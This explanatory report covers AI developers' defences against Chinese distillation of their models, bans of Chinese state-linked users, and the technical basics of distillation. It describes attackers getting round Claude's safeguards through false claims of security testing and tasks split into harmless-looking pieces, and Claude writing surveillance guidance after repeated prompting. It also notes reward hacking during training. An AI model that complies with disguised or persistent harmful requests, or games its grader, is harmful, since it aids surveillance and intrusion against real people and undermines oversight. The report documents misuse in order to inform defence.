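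A second defence is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning and stops them. Anthropic says the classifier mistakenly blocks less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. The third defence discourages repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

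According to Anthropic, distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of reasoning than before. This figure is more informative than a count of banned accounts because it measures what distillers obtain. But Anthropic calls the evidence early, and it can count only the extraction it detects, so both the old and new totals miss requests that look like normal work. The figure also excludes Claude's final answers, which a competitor can still collect.

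Distillers can also move to a model with weaker protection. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, then gave up and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. In October Anthropic urged other developers and cloud platforms to build similar defences. It said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, and acknowledged that doing nothing would be easier.

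These changes make Claude harder to copy, but they do little to keep Chinese users out. A programmer in Shanghai who reaches Claude through a reseller and only wants working code doesn't need the hidden reasoning.

### The costs for other users

Stricter enforcement increases the risk of banning people who have done nothing wrong. No AI Lockout, a campaign about lost accounts, quotes Anthropic's figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for July to December 2025, or about 3.3 per cent of appeals. For the same months of 2024, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans, or about 4.2 per cent.

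Neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans. Some people banned by mistake never appeal, and reviewers may wrongly reject the appeals of others. But many banned accounts probably belong to spammers or resellers who just open new ones. The figures also cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many people lost their accounts because Anthropic wrongly placed them in China.

Some of the people at risk are victims of the resellers. Anthropic says proxy services often use API keys stolen from real companies, and blocking a stolen key can also interrupt its owner's work. Developers with no connection to China have had to adapt their software to preserved thinking, particularly software that shortens or rewrites long conversations. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a company that sends a million harmless requests a month could have as many as 1,000 of them blocked and still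 pay for them.

The bar also causes problems for researchers and students. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most. Researchers in China aren't permitted to have accounts, and those who use a reseller can't be sure which model they are studying.

Zhang and colleagues compared eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models, as sold by three of the resellers, with the official versions. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of questions correctly on a medical exam through the official API, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. Harmfulness scores also differed, and some were nearly twice the official figure. A safety study that reaches an American model through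 a reseller could therefore report the faults of a different model.

The tests didn't include Claude, and identifying a model from its answers isn't certain. Researchers use resellers to save money as well as to get around regional bars. Zhang and colleagues don't consider using a reseller misconduct in itself, but they recommend that researchers disclose in their papers how they accessed a model.

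The bar also creates privacy risks. Anthropic collects identity documents and selfies from users it suspects, including some who turn out to be legitimate. People who use a reseller expose every prompt and answer to its operator, and individuals without a clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified. Qian warns that criminals could open bank accounts in other people's names by reusing the faces and documents gathered to pass Anthropic's checks.

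### How much use gets through?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The January 2026 edition gave 1.45 million for the previous six months, and the August 2025 edition gave 690,000 for the six months before that. The rise could mean that Anthropic got better at finding forbidden accounts, that resellers opened many more of them, or both.

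The totals also combine bans for very different reasons. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated misuse, other breaches of the company's terms, and opening an account from an unsupported location as reasons for a ban. The totals also don't show how many users lost access, because a reseller may lose a hundred accounts in a week and keep all its customers, and a single remaining account can serve dozens of people.

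A better measure would be the share of Claude's total traffic that goes to barred users. Anthropic could estimate it by picking active accounts at random, investigating each closely and weighting the results by each account's usage. Investigators would still miss some skilled resellers, but the sample would include accounts that had not been flagged.

Another method compares two independent ways of finding forbidden accounts. Suppose payment records identify 1,000 accounts and a classifier identifies 800, with 400 on both lists. The classifier has found 40 per cent of the accounts known from payment records. If it finds the same share of all forbidden accounts, the total is:

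1,000 × 800 ÷ 400 = 2,000

The two methods together have found 1,400 different accounts, which leaves about 600 undetected. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate of 600 would probably be too low, because a careful reseller is likely to escape both methods.

Outside researchers could test the bar by buying access from a sample of resellers, checking whether the answers come from Claude, and recording the price and how long each service lasts. If genuine access became more expensive and less reliable, the bar would be getting tighter. Advertised prices alone can't show this, because a reseller offering Claude at a tenth of the official price may not be supplying Claude.

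## When are users linked to the Chinese state banned?

OpenAI and Anthropic usually ban users linked to the Chinese state for what they do with a model, such as tracking dissidents, running fake social media accounts, breaking into computer networks or designing weapons. Both companies forbid these activities for everyone, and using their models from mainland China also breaks their location rules. A developer can therefore close an account without knowing which agency, if any, is behind it. Anthropic closed the account of a user in China who was planning a system to intercept torpedoes, citing its rules on weapons and location, and said it could not attribute the activity to a specific entity.

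The user's employer matters more when the company publishes the case, because it may then be accusing a government.

### How investigators look for a state link

An investigation can start with an automated warning, a search by the company's staff or a tip from outside. Anthropic opened one after hearing from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group, and another after OpenAI told it about a suspected influence campaign in Kenya.

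Investigators then read the user's requests. These can reveal who the user works for, because people paste in drafts of reports to their superiors, including project names and office jargon. One user told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. But users also lie about their work. The person planning the torpedo defence claimed to make equipment for the American defence industry, but asked for a proposal in Chinese that Anthropic believes was meant for the Chinese navy.

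Language and working hours can help locate a user. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a few ChatGPT users who drafted emails under the name of a Hong Kong firm, offering paid consulting work to American state officials and policy analysts. The users wrote their requests in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland, while Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. They worked mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs. OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland. The emails resembled approaches by foreign intelligence services, but nothing showed that the users worked for one, and OpenAI wrote only of "a possible intention for adversarial recruitment".

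Servers and internet addresses can connect an account to a known group. According to OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025), the company banned accounts in June 2025 that used infrastructure related to two hacking groups that other investigators had already attributed to China. Such a link is only as reliable as the earlier attribution. It can also be a coincidence, because unrelated people rent the same servers and VPNs.

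Technical skill used to be another clue to state involvement, since only governments could afford large teams of expert hackers. Anthropic now considers it unreliable because AI lets one person do the work of such a team. Anthropic traced attacks on about fifty organisations to a group in the Chinese city of Changsha that included two undergraduates. The group collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, and one of the students was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. But the group's hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence operation. Anthropic called the activity espionage but did not name an agency behind it.

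Investigators usually have better evidence that a user is in China than evidence about who employs them. Showing that the employer ordered the work is even harder.

### Grades of confidence

Anthropic grades some of its conclusions as low, medium or high confidence, much as American intelligence agencies do. For the agencies, high confidence means that a judgement rests on good information from several sources, though it can still be wrong. Low confidence means that the information is thin or hard to corroborate.

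Each confidence grade applies to one statement rather than to a whole case. Anthropic says without qualification that an operation against Uyghurs in Syria was aligned with the Chinese government, but it has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of the service. In another surveillance case, it has high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor.

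OpenAI mostly uses ordinary words such as "likely" and "apparently" to express uncertainty. "Likely originated in China" refers to where accounts came from, while "associated with Chinese law enforcement" refers to a person's connections. "Aligned with" the government is a weaker claim, because a private company or a nationalist volunteer can share the government's aims.

### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI banned hackers working for several governments in February 2024 and said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models gave them only "limited, incremental capabilities". Most of its later Chinese cases involve surveillance or propaganda.

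OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) describes a group of users who asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a surveillance tool and fix its code. The tool was supposed to search X, Facebook and other platforms for political discussions about China, especially calls to join human rights protests, and pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. ChatGPT wrote the pitches and helped with the code. But the code mostly relied on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to analyse the posts, and OpenAI saw no sign of the tool running on its own models.

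The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents who were watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify these claims, and sales documents are weak evidence for them because sellers want customers to think that important people already use the product. The same accounts wrote comments about dissident groups, but OpenAI could not find the comments online. It banned the accounts and judged from their behaviour that they probably came from China, but did not name an agency. OpenAI's full report that month, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), described a second operation, which produced anti-American articles in Spanish.

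Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's next report, in June 2025, probably came from China, according to a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025).

In October 2025 OpenAI described two users who had asked ChatGPT for help with proposals for monitoring people. One wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would look for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. The other, probably connected to a government entity, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs classed as high-risk. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) does not report that ChatGPT refused either request. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any agency had used such a system.

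Other users in the same group asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question. Another user asked for a daily summary of China-related news, including sensitive subjects such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, which a journalist might also request. OpenAI banned this user as well, and its account suggests that the apparent government link mattered more than the request. OpenAI also said the activity looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it.

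The most detailed case was published in February 2026. In mid-October 2025, a user OpenAI associates with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included hostile comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

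OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report and found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, alongside cartoons that matched the plan. The YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI found no sign that its models had produced any of this material.

The same user had ChatGPT edit reports on a much larger effort, which the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts, and officers posing as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident. One update counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. Harassment can still do harm when few people engage with it, because a threat only has to reach its target. According to the reports, some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI could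 not confirm many of these claims, but it banned the account.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups of banned accounts. The first group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans, used ChatGPT to write comments and make images that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and posted them on X with links to genuine news stories. They also asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

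The second group produced comments and cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy. It also asked for a system to watch "key persons" on social media. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on how to collect it. The users' vocabulary suggested they were connected to China's public security system, although OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. OpenAI found that most of the posts got little or no engagement. Its October 2026 report dealt with Russia and Iran instead, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

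### Anthropic's hacking and surveillance cases

In November 2025, Anthropic said it had caught hackers using Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and had split the work into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. Only a small number of the attempted intrusions succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

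Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the affected organisations and the authorities. Some security researchers complained that it had published no technical traces, such as the hackers' internet addresses, that would let others investigate. Anthropic included such traces for several cases in its September 2026 report. In that report, it describes the earlier campaign as "suspected" state-sponsored and says criminals and lone activists have since adopted the same methods.

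The September report also describes four Chinese surveillance operations. In the one aimed at Uyghurs in Syria, the user wanted to recruit informants who could report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude helped pick out people who might be vulnerable, drafted messages to them in Syrian Arabic and translated their replies for the user, who apparently spoke no Arabic. Claude refused several requests, including help with covert interrogation and creating fake identities on a large scale. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone agreed to become an informant.

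A second operation compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong members and Taiwanese Christians, including anything that might serve as leverage over them. Anthropic writes in its introduction that a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* repeated this. But the detailed case study describes only one operator doing work that would otherwise need a team, which is weaker evidence that Claude replaced any analysts.

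The third set of cases involved local police and state security. Claude first refused to prepare a report on people the authorities considered troublesome, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close monitoring or a coercive summons. A state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on activists abroad and asked about the route of a protest march in Vancouver. Claude complied over many sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had not worked consistently.

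In the remaining operation, a probable government contractor had Claude turn 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into briefings for officials. Claude scored each article for political sensitivity and rewrote it in official terminology. Some briefings recommended actions that only a state could take.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, The Next Web reported. The cases fit this description, since Chinese authorities were watching Uyghurs, Tibetans and Falun Gong long before they had language models.

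### Military users

Three of the six weapons cases in Anthropic's September report came from China. In one, Claude wrote much of a proposal of more than 200 pages for a torpedo defence, and criticised its own drafts in the role of a hostile reviewer. Another user built software for planning attacks on an opponent's radar and air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked this user to research institutions including the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences. The third user collected public information on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers, and wrote briefings for senior officials.

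Anthropic banned the accounts in all three cases. It did not claim that any of the work had led to a weapon in service, and it had limited ways to find out. A long proposal, for example, may not persuade a navy to buy anything.

### How much can outsiders check?

OpenAI's case about the Japanese prime minister is among the easiest to check because the hashtag and cartoons were public. OpenAI also matched the user's description of a fake obituary for a living dissident to a 2023 Voice of America report. These matches support the claim that the user knew about real operations, but outsiders would need evidence that OpenAI has not published to confirm that the user worked with the police.

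Much of the evidence about scale also comes from the users themselves. An official reporting to a superior has reason to exaggerate the number of posts and the damage to an opponent. OpenAI says it can neither prove nor disprove all of this user's claims.

OpenAI found users targeting Teacher Li in both of its 2026 reports on China, and Anthropic found a municipal police unit tracking his account. Together, these findings make it more likely that Chinese authorities have a sustained interest in him, though they don't show that the same people were behind all three cases.

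Both companies also have an interest in how the public sees China, because they compete with Chinese developers and want favourable policies from Washington. OpenAI's June 2026 report discussed a foreign campaign against data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business, and against the company's reputation. The report could lead readers to think that China invented the opposition to data centres, although OpenAI did say that the debate was legitimate and that the campaign had not spread beyond the accounts running it.

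Anthropic says it chose its published cases because they were notable and novel, not because they were typical misuse, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common Chinese state use is or whether other governments do more of it. Information from other developers is less complete. When The Washington Times (2025) asked about Chinese misuse of their models, Google pointed to a report from January 2025, Microsoft declined to comment and xAI did not respond.

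The Chinese government generally denies sponsoring hackers and says it opposes cyberattacks. Its denials don't settle individual cases, since a government would probably deny a true accusation as well as a false one. The developers could answer sceptics better by letting independent investigators examine the evidence under a confidentiality agreement.

### Who counts as state-linked?

A "state-linked" user can be anyone from an officer on duty to an employee of a government contractor. The difference affects who is responsible. If a police bureau writes a manual on using Claude for surveillance, its managers have presumably approved the practice, but an employee who uses ChatGPT to tidy up a report may not have permission.

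| Case | Who the developer thinks was behind it |
|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | One person associated with Chinese law enforcement |
| Posts about data centres | Staff of a private company with provincial government clients |
| Posts about tariffs | People probably supporting the Communist Party's interests; institution unknown |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | Probably a state security contractor, with low confidence |
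| Reports on "stability" | A municipal cyber police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau |
| Software for attacking air defences | A defence researcher linked to military institutions |

Anthropic listed the student, the police unit and the bureau as parts of one campaign. All three may have served the same policy, but a student's project is much weaker evidence of an official programme than a bureau's manual.

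### What happens after a ban

A ban stops one way of using the model, but it also prevents the developer from seeing what the user does next. The user behind the campaign against Takaichi still had an account two weeks after ChatGPT refused to help, and only because of this did OpenAI learn that the campaign had gone ahead. If OpenAI had closed the account immediately, the user would probably have taken the later status report to another model. But if a developer keeps a harmful user's account open to watch them, the model may go on helping them.

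Many of these users already had alternatives. The person in the Takaichi case claimed that teams in their province had tried DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines, where no American company could see the requests. The user who built the air-defence software had connected it to a model on an internal network. OpenAI could not explain why the people behind the June 2026 campaigns had used ChatGPT when the Chinese state seems to prefer models it can run itself.

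Some users also return after being banned. Anthropic describes a service that gave hidden access to Claude to life scientists in unsupported countries, including researchers connected to military institutions. Anthropic did not name the countries. It banned the accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, but the operator regained access within days. The service later used a more permissive model for biology questions that Claude might refuse.

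A state user can reach Claude without trying to. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and had submitted footage of a person under surveillance, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. If Anthropic is right, this user had no Claude account to ban and may have believed the answers came from a Chinese model.

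## What is distillation, and how much can a rival gain from it?

In distillation, one AI model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). Google researchers developed the method to make large models smaller and cheaper to run, but it can also pass some of a model's skills to a competitor. The competitor still has to build a capable model of its own first. People who follow the industry disagree about how much of China's recent progress comes from distilling American models.

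### The original method

Large models are often accurate but too expensive to serve to millions of people. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean addressed this by training a small model to imitate a large one, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators.

Their method uses the probabilities the teacher gives to all possible answers, not just its final answer. For a photo of a BMW, a program that identifies pictures may give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than the probability for "carrot". A human label would be only "BMW", while the teacher's probabilities also show the student that a BMW looks more like a truck than like a vegetable.

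These small probabilities are often so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore made them larger with a setting called temperature. A neural network first gives each possible answer a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of answer i, q_i is its probability and T is the temperature, normally 1. The sum runs over all possible answers, so the probabilities add up to 1. A higher temperature moves some probability from the most likely answer to the others. The table shows this for a teacher that scores three answers 4, 2 and 0.

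| Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The order of the answers stays the same, but the least likely one now has more than five times its former probability. The student calculates its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training adjusts it to reduce a number called the loss:

Loss = a × T² × H(p, q) + b × H(y, q′)

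The first part compares the teacher's softened probabilities, p, with the student's, q. The second compares the correct answer, y, with the student's probabilities at temperature 1, q′. H is the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i ln q_i, which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the target. a and b weight the two parts, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with b much smaller than a. Raising the temperature weakens the first part's effect on training, and multiplying by T² makes up for this.

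Suppose the student gives the same three answers scores of 2, 2 and 0, so it can't tell the first two apart. At temperature 2 its probabilities are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and its cross-entropy with the teacher is 0.95. The first answer is correct, and the student gives it a probability of 0.47 at temperature 1, which makes the second cross-entropy 0.76. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is:

0.9 × 4 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.76 = 3.50

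A student that matched the teacher's scores exactly would have a loss of about 3.0. Training therefore raises the student's score for the first answer and lowers the other two, then repeats this for many more examples.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave "3" for images of other digits.

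The method also worked on a speech recognition system similar to one in Google's Android phones. Averaging the predictions of ten models improved accuracy, and a single distilled model kept more than 80 per cent of that improvement.

### What a customer can copy through an API

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which can hold more than 100,000. A company that distils its own model can use all of these probabilities. An API customer sees only the text and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so a rival can't use the original method on a closed model.

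The text still contains some of this information. If the teacher in the example picks answers at random according to its probabilities at temperature 1, a hundred identical requests will return the first answer about 87 times and the second about 12 times. The customer can estimate the probabilities this way, but needs a hundred requests to learn roughly what the owner can read from one.

Distillers of language models now often use the simpler method of prompting one model to write training data for another, as Helen Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

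Answers are the easiest data to collect. A developer sends the teacher thousands of questions, throws out the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest, token by token, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It resembles the second part of the loss formula, with the teacher's text as the correct answer. The developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it for many students. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the attraction for Chinese teams short of computing power, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

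A distiller may also want the teacher's reasoning. The answer to a hard maths problem may be a single number, which teaches a student little about solving the next one, while the reasoning shows the steps, including mistakes and corrections. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning from an earlier version of the model, which attempted each problem several times. DeepSeek kept only the correct solutions. A rival that could see Claude's full reasoning could filter it in the same way, so Anthropic now hides the full text.

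The third method uses the teacher as a grader during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A computer can check a maths answer or run a program, but an essay needs a judge. Suppose a student writes four essays and the teacher grades them 8, 6, 6 and 4. DeepSeek's training method subtracts the average grade and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the grades are spread out:

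(8 − 6) ÷ 1.41 = 1.41

The best essay gets 1.41, the middle two get 0 and the worst gets −1.41. Training then makes the student more likely to write like the best essay and less likely to write like the worst. The student learns the teacher's judgement of what is good without training on any essay the teacher wrote.

DeepSeek used its own V3 model as a judge when training R1. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, and DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train a separate grading model. A company that did this with a rival's model would need access only until it had collected enough judgements. But the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of improving, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this when it trained for too long on a model's grades, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage.

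### Legitimate uses

Google distils its larger Gemini models into the faster, cheaper Gemini Flash. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek distilled some of R1's reasoning ability back into V3. DeepSeek also published several small models distilled from R1. Academic researchers distil commercial models for experiments, which Toner told the Senate most people regard as legitimate if the researchers are not trying to build a commercial competitor.

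Chinese critics of the American accusations point out that distillation is common. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports an interview in which Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, called it a widely adopted way of compressing models. Anthropic agrees that it is widely used. The companies disagree about whether a developer had permission to use a particular teacher model and whether it used that model at all.

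### How large are the reported campaigns?

The number of exchanges in an alleged campaign is hard to interpret without a comparison, and DeepSeek has published figures for two of its own models that can provide one.

The smallest of the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 was the one it attributed to DeepSeek, with more than 150,000 exchanges. The figure appears in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. DeepSeek used 804,745 examples for R1's main round of supervised fine-tuning:

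150,000 ÷ 804,745 = 0.19

If every exchange gave DeepSeek one usable example, the campaign would have supplied about a fifth as many examples as R1's dataset contained. That would be a substantial addition, but a short answer from Claude would be worth less than a long worked solution, and R1's examples were long. They averaged 5,355 tokens, with about 7,400 for programming and about 1,400 for general tasks such as writing.

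The largest campaign is the one that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in September 2026. It involved 151 million of the nearly 200 million exchanges in that month's accusations, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text:

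151 billion ÷ 14.8 trillion = 0.01

At 1,000 tokens each, the exchanges would make up about 1 per cent of V3's pre-training data. If Claude's answers were as long as R1's examples, the share would be about 5.5 per cent. Even then, the campaign could not have replaced pre-training.

The Alibaba campaign's 151 billion tokens would be about 35 times R1's fine-tuning data, which came to about 4.3 billion tokens. This is the more useful comparison because distillers mostly want answers for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where a few billion well-chosen tokens can change a model a great deal.

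These later stages can also require little computing power. For DeepSeek's V3, they took about 5,000 of the 2.79 million GPU hours in the full training run, or less than 0.2 per cent (a GPU hour is one chip working for an hour). Pre-training took nearly all the rest. A developer that distils Claude still needs the chips for pre-training, and mainly saves the work of producing good examples. DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier research and failed experiments, where using another model's answers might save the most.

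None of these comparisons shows what happened to Claude's answers. V3 and R1 came out more than a year before Anthropic published its counts, and the Alibaba campaign targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, both much newer models. The counts may also include other companies' traffic and requests that nobody meant to use for training. A single programming task can take dozens of exchanges, and a developer may discard most of what it collects.

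### What students gain and fail to gain

DeepSeek tested R1 after each stage of training, and the results give some idea of what worked examples add. It first trained R1-Zero from the V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero had no worked solutions to copy, only a check on whether its final answers were right. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

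DeepSeek then built R1 from the same base model, this time alternating worked examples with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Following instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Editing code (Aider) | Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 46.6 | 77.9 | 12.2 | 43.2 |
| R1: a few thousand examples | 71.7 | 59.0 | 6.7 | 39.6 |
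| Then reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 74.0 | 25.6 | 44.6 |
| Then about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 44.8 | 45.6 |
| Then more reinforcement learning | 83.3 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 49.2 |

With only a few thousand examples, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but did worse at mathematics. The 800,000 examples added 19 points on Aider, 4 on AIME and only 1 on SWE-bench Verified. Aider and SWE-bench Verified both test programming, so the benefit of worked examples can vary widely even among programming skills.

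DeepSeek's own models wrote most of these examples. A stronger teacher might have produced larger gains, so the table doesn't measure how much Claude's answers would help a Chinese developer. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, the table does show that a capable laboratory can make large gains in reasoning without a rival's worked solutions. DeepSeek's models were not completely independent of rivals, though. The company acknowledged that the web pages in V3's pre-training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them on purpose.

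Small models can gain a lot from learning from a strong teacher model. DeepSeek reported that the small models it distilled from R1 beat the versions their original developers had tuned to follow instructions. The gain also depends on the kind of data. In Anthropic's test, a student model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 8.6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than one trained on summaries. That gap doesn't measure the total benefit of copying Claude, because both students learned from Claude's work.

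A student model may also be too small to match everything its teacher can do, and its training covers only what the distiller thought to ask about. Copying answers doesn't reveal how the teacher was trained, so a developer that relies on copying may have to wait for the next American model before it can improve its own again. Reinforcement learning can improve a student beyond its teacher on tasks where a computer can check the results, but the developer then needs its own chips, training problems and expertise.

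### What Chinese documents describe

Reuters has looked for evidence in what Chinese researchers and companies publish. Its first review, in July 2026, covered more than 80 papers and patents and drew on research by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that researchers linked to the Chinese military used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train small, specialised models that could run on local computers.

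The second review, in November, covered more than 300 documents, including company disclosures, job advertisements and government papers. Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies had developed software to automate it, and specialist workers were preparing the training material. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but contained no instruction to use American models as teachers.

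One of the papers shows how little data a project may need. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The dataset was about 1 per cent of the size of R1's. A customer who wants a few thousand answers is much harder to notice than one who sends millions of requests. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on whoever makes the more advanced models.

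Later papers describe other uses of American models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem, and trained a smaller model to make such plans itself.

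These papers are good evidence that the practice is common, because the researchers describe it themselves and had no obvious reason to invent it. They are weaker evidence about why the best Chinese models have improved. Many of the projects aimed to make a small model better at one task, which a developer can do without getting closer to the best American models. Companies may also leave their most important methods out of their publications, so distillation could play a larger role than the papers show.

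### How much of China's progress does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, AsiaOne reported, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in its own version, since the official's view supports tighter restrictions and people close to the developers would like them to get credit for their work.

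Toner took a position between the two in April 2026. She said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models and that this probably gave them at least some benefit. But she told the senators that public information did not show how large the benefit was, and she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main factor. In her view, it lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its work but not copy a whole model.

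Toner gave two other explanations for China's progress: Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative, and American companies can lose information in other ways. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. She did not trace any of this material to a particular Chinese model, so these cases don't show how much Chinese developers gained from such losses.

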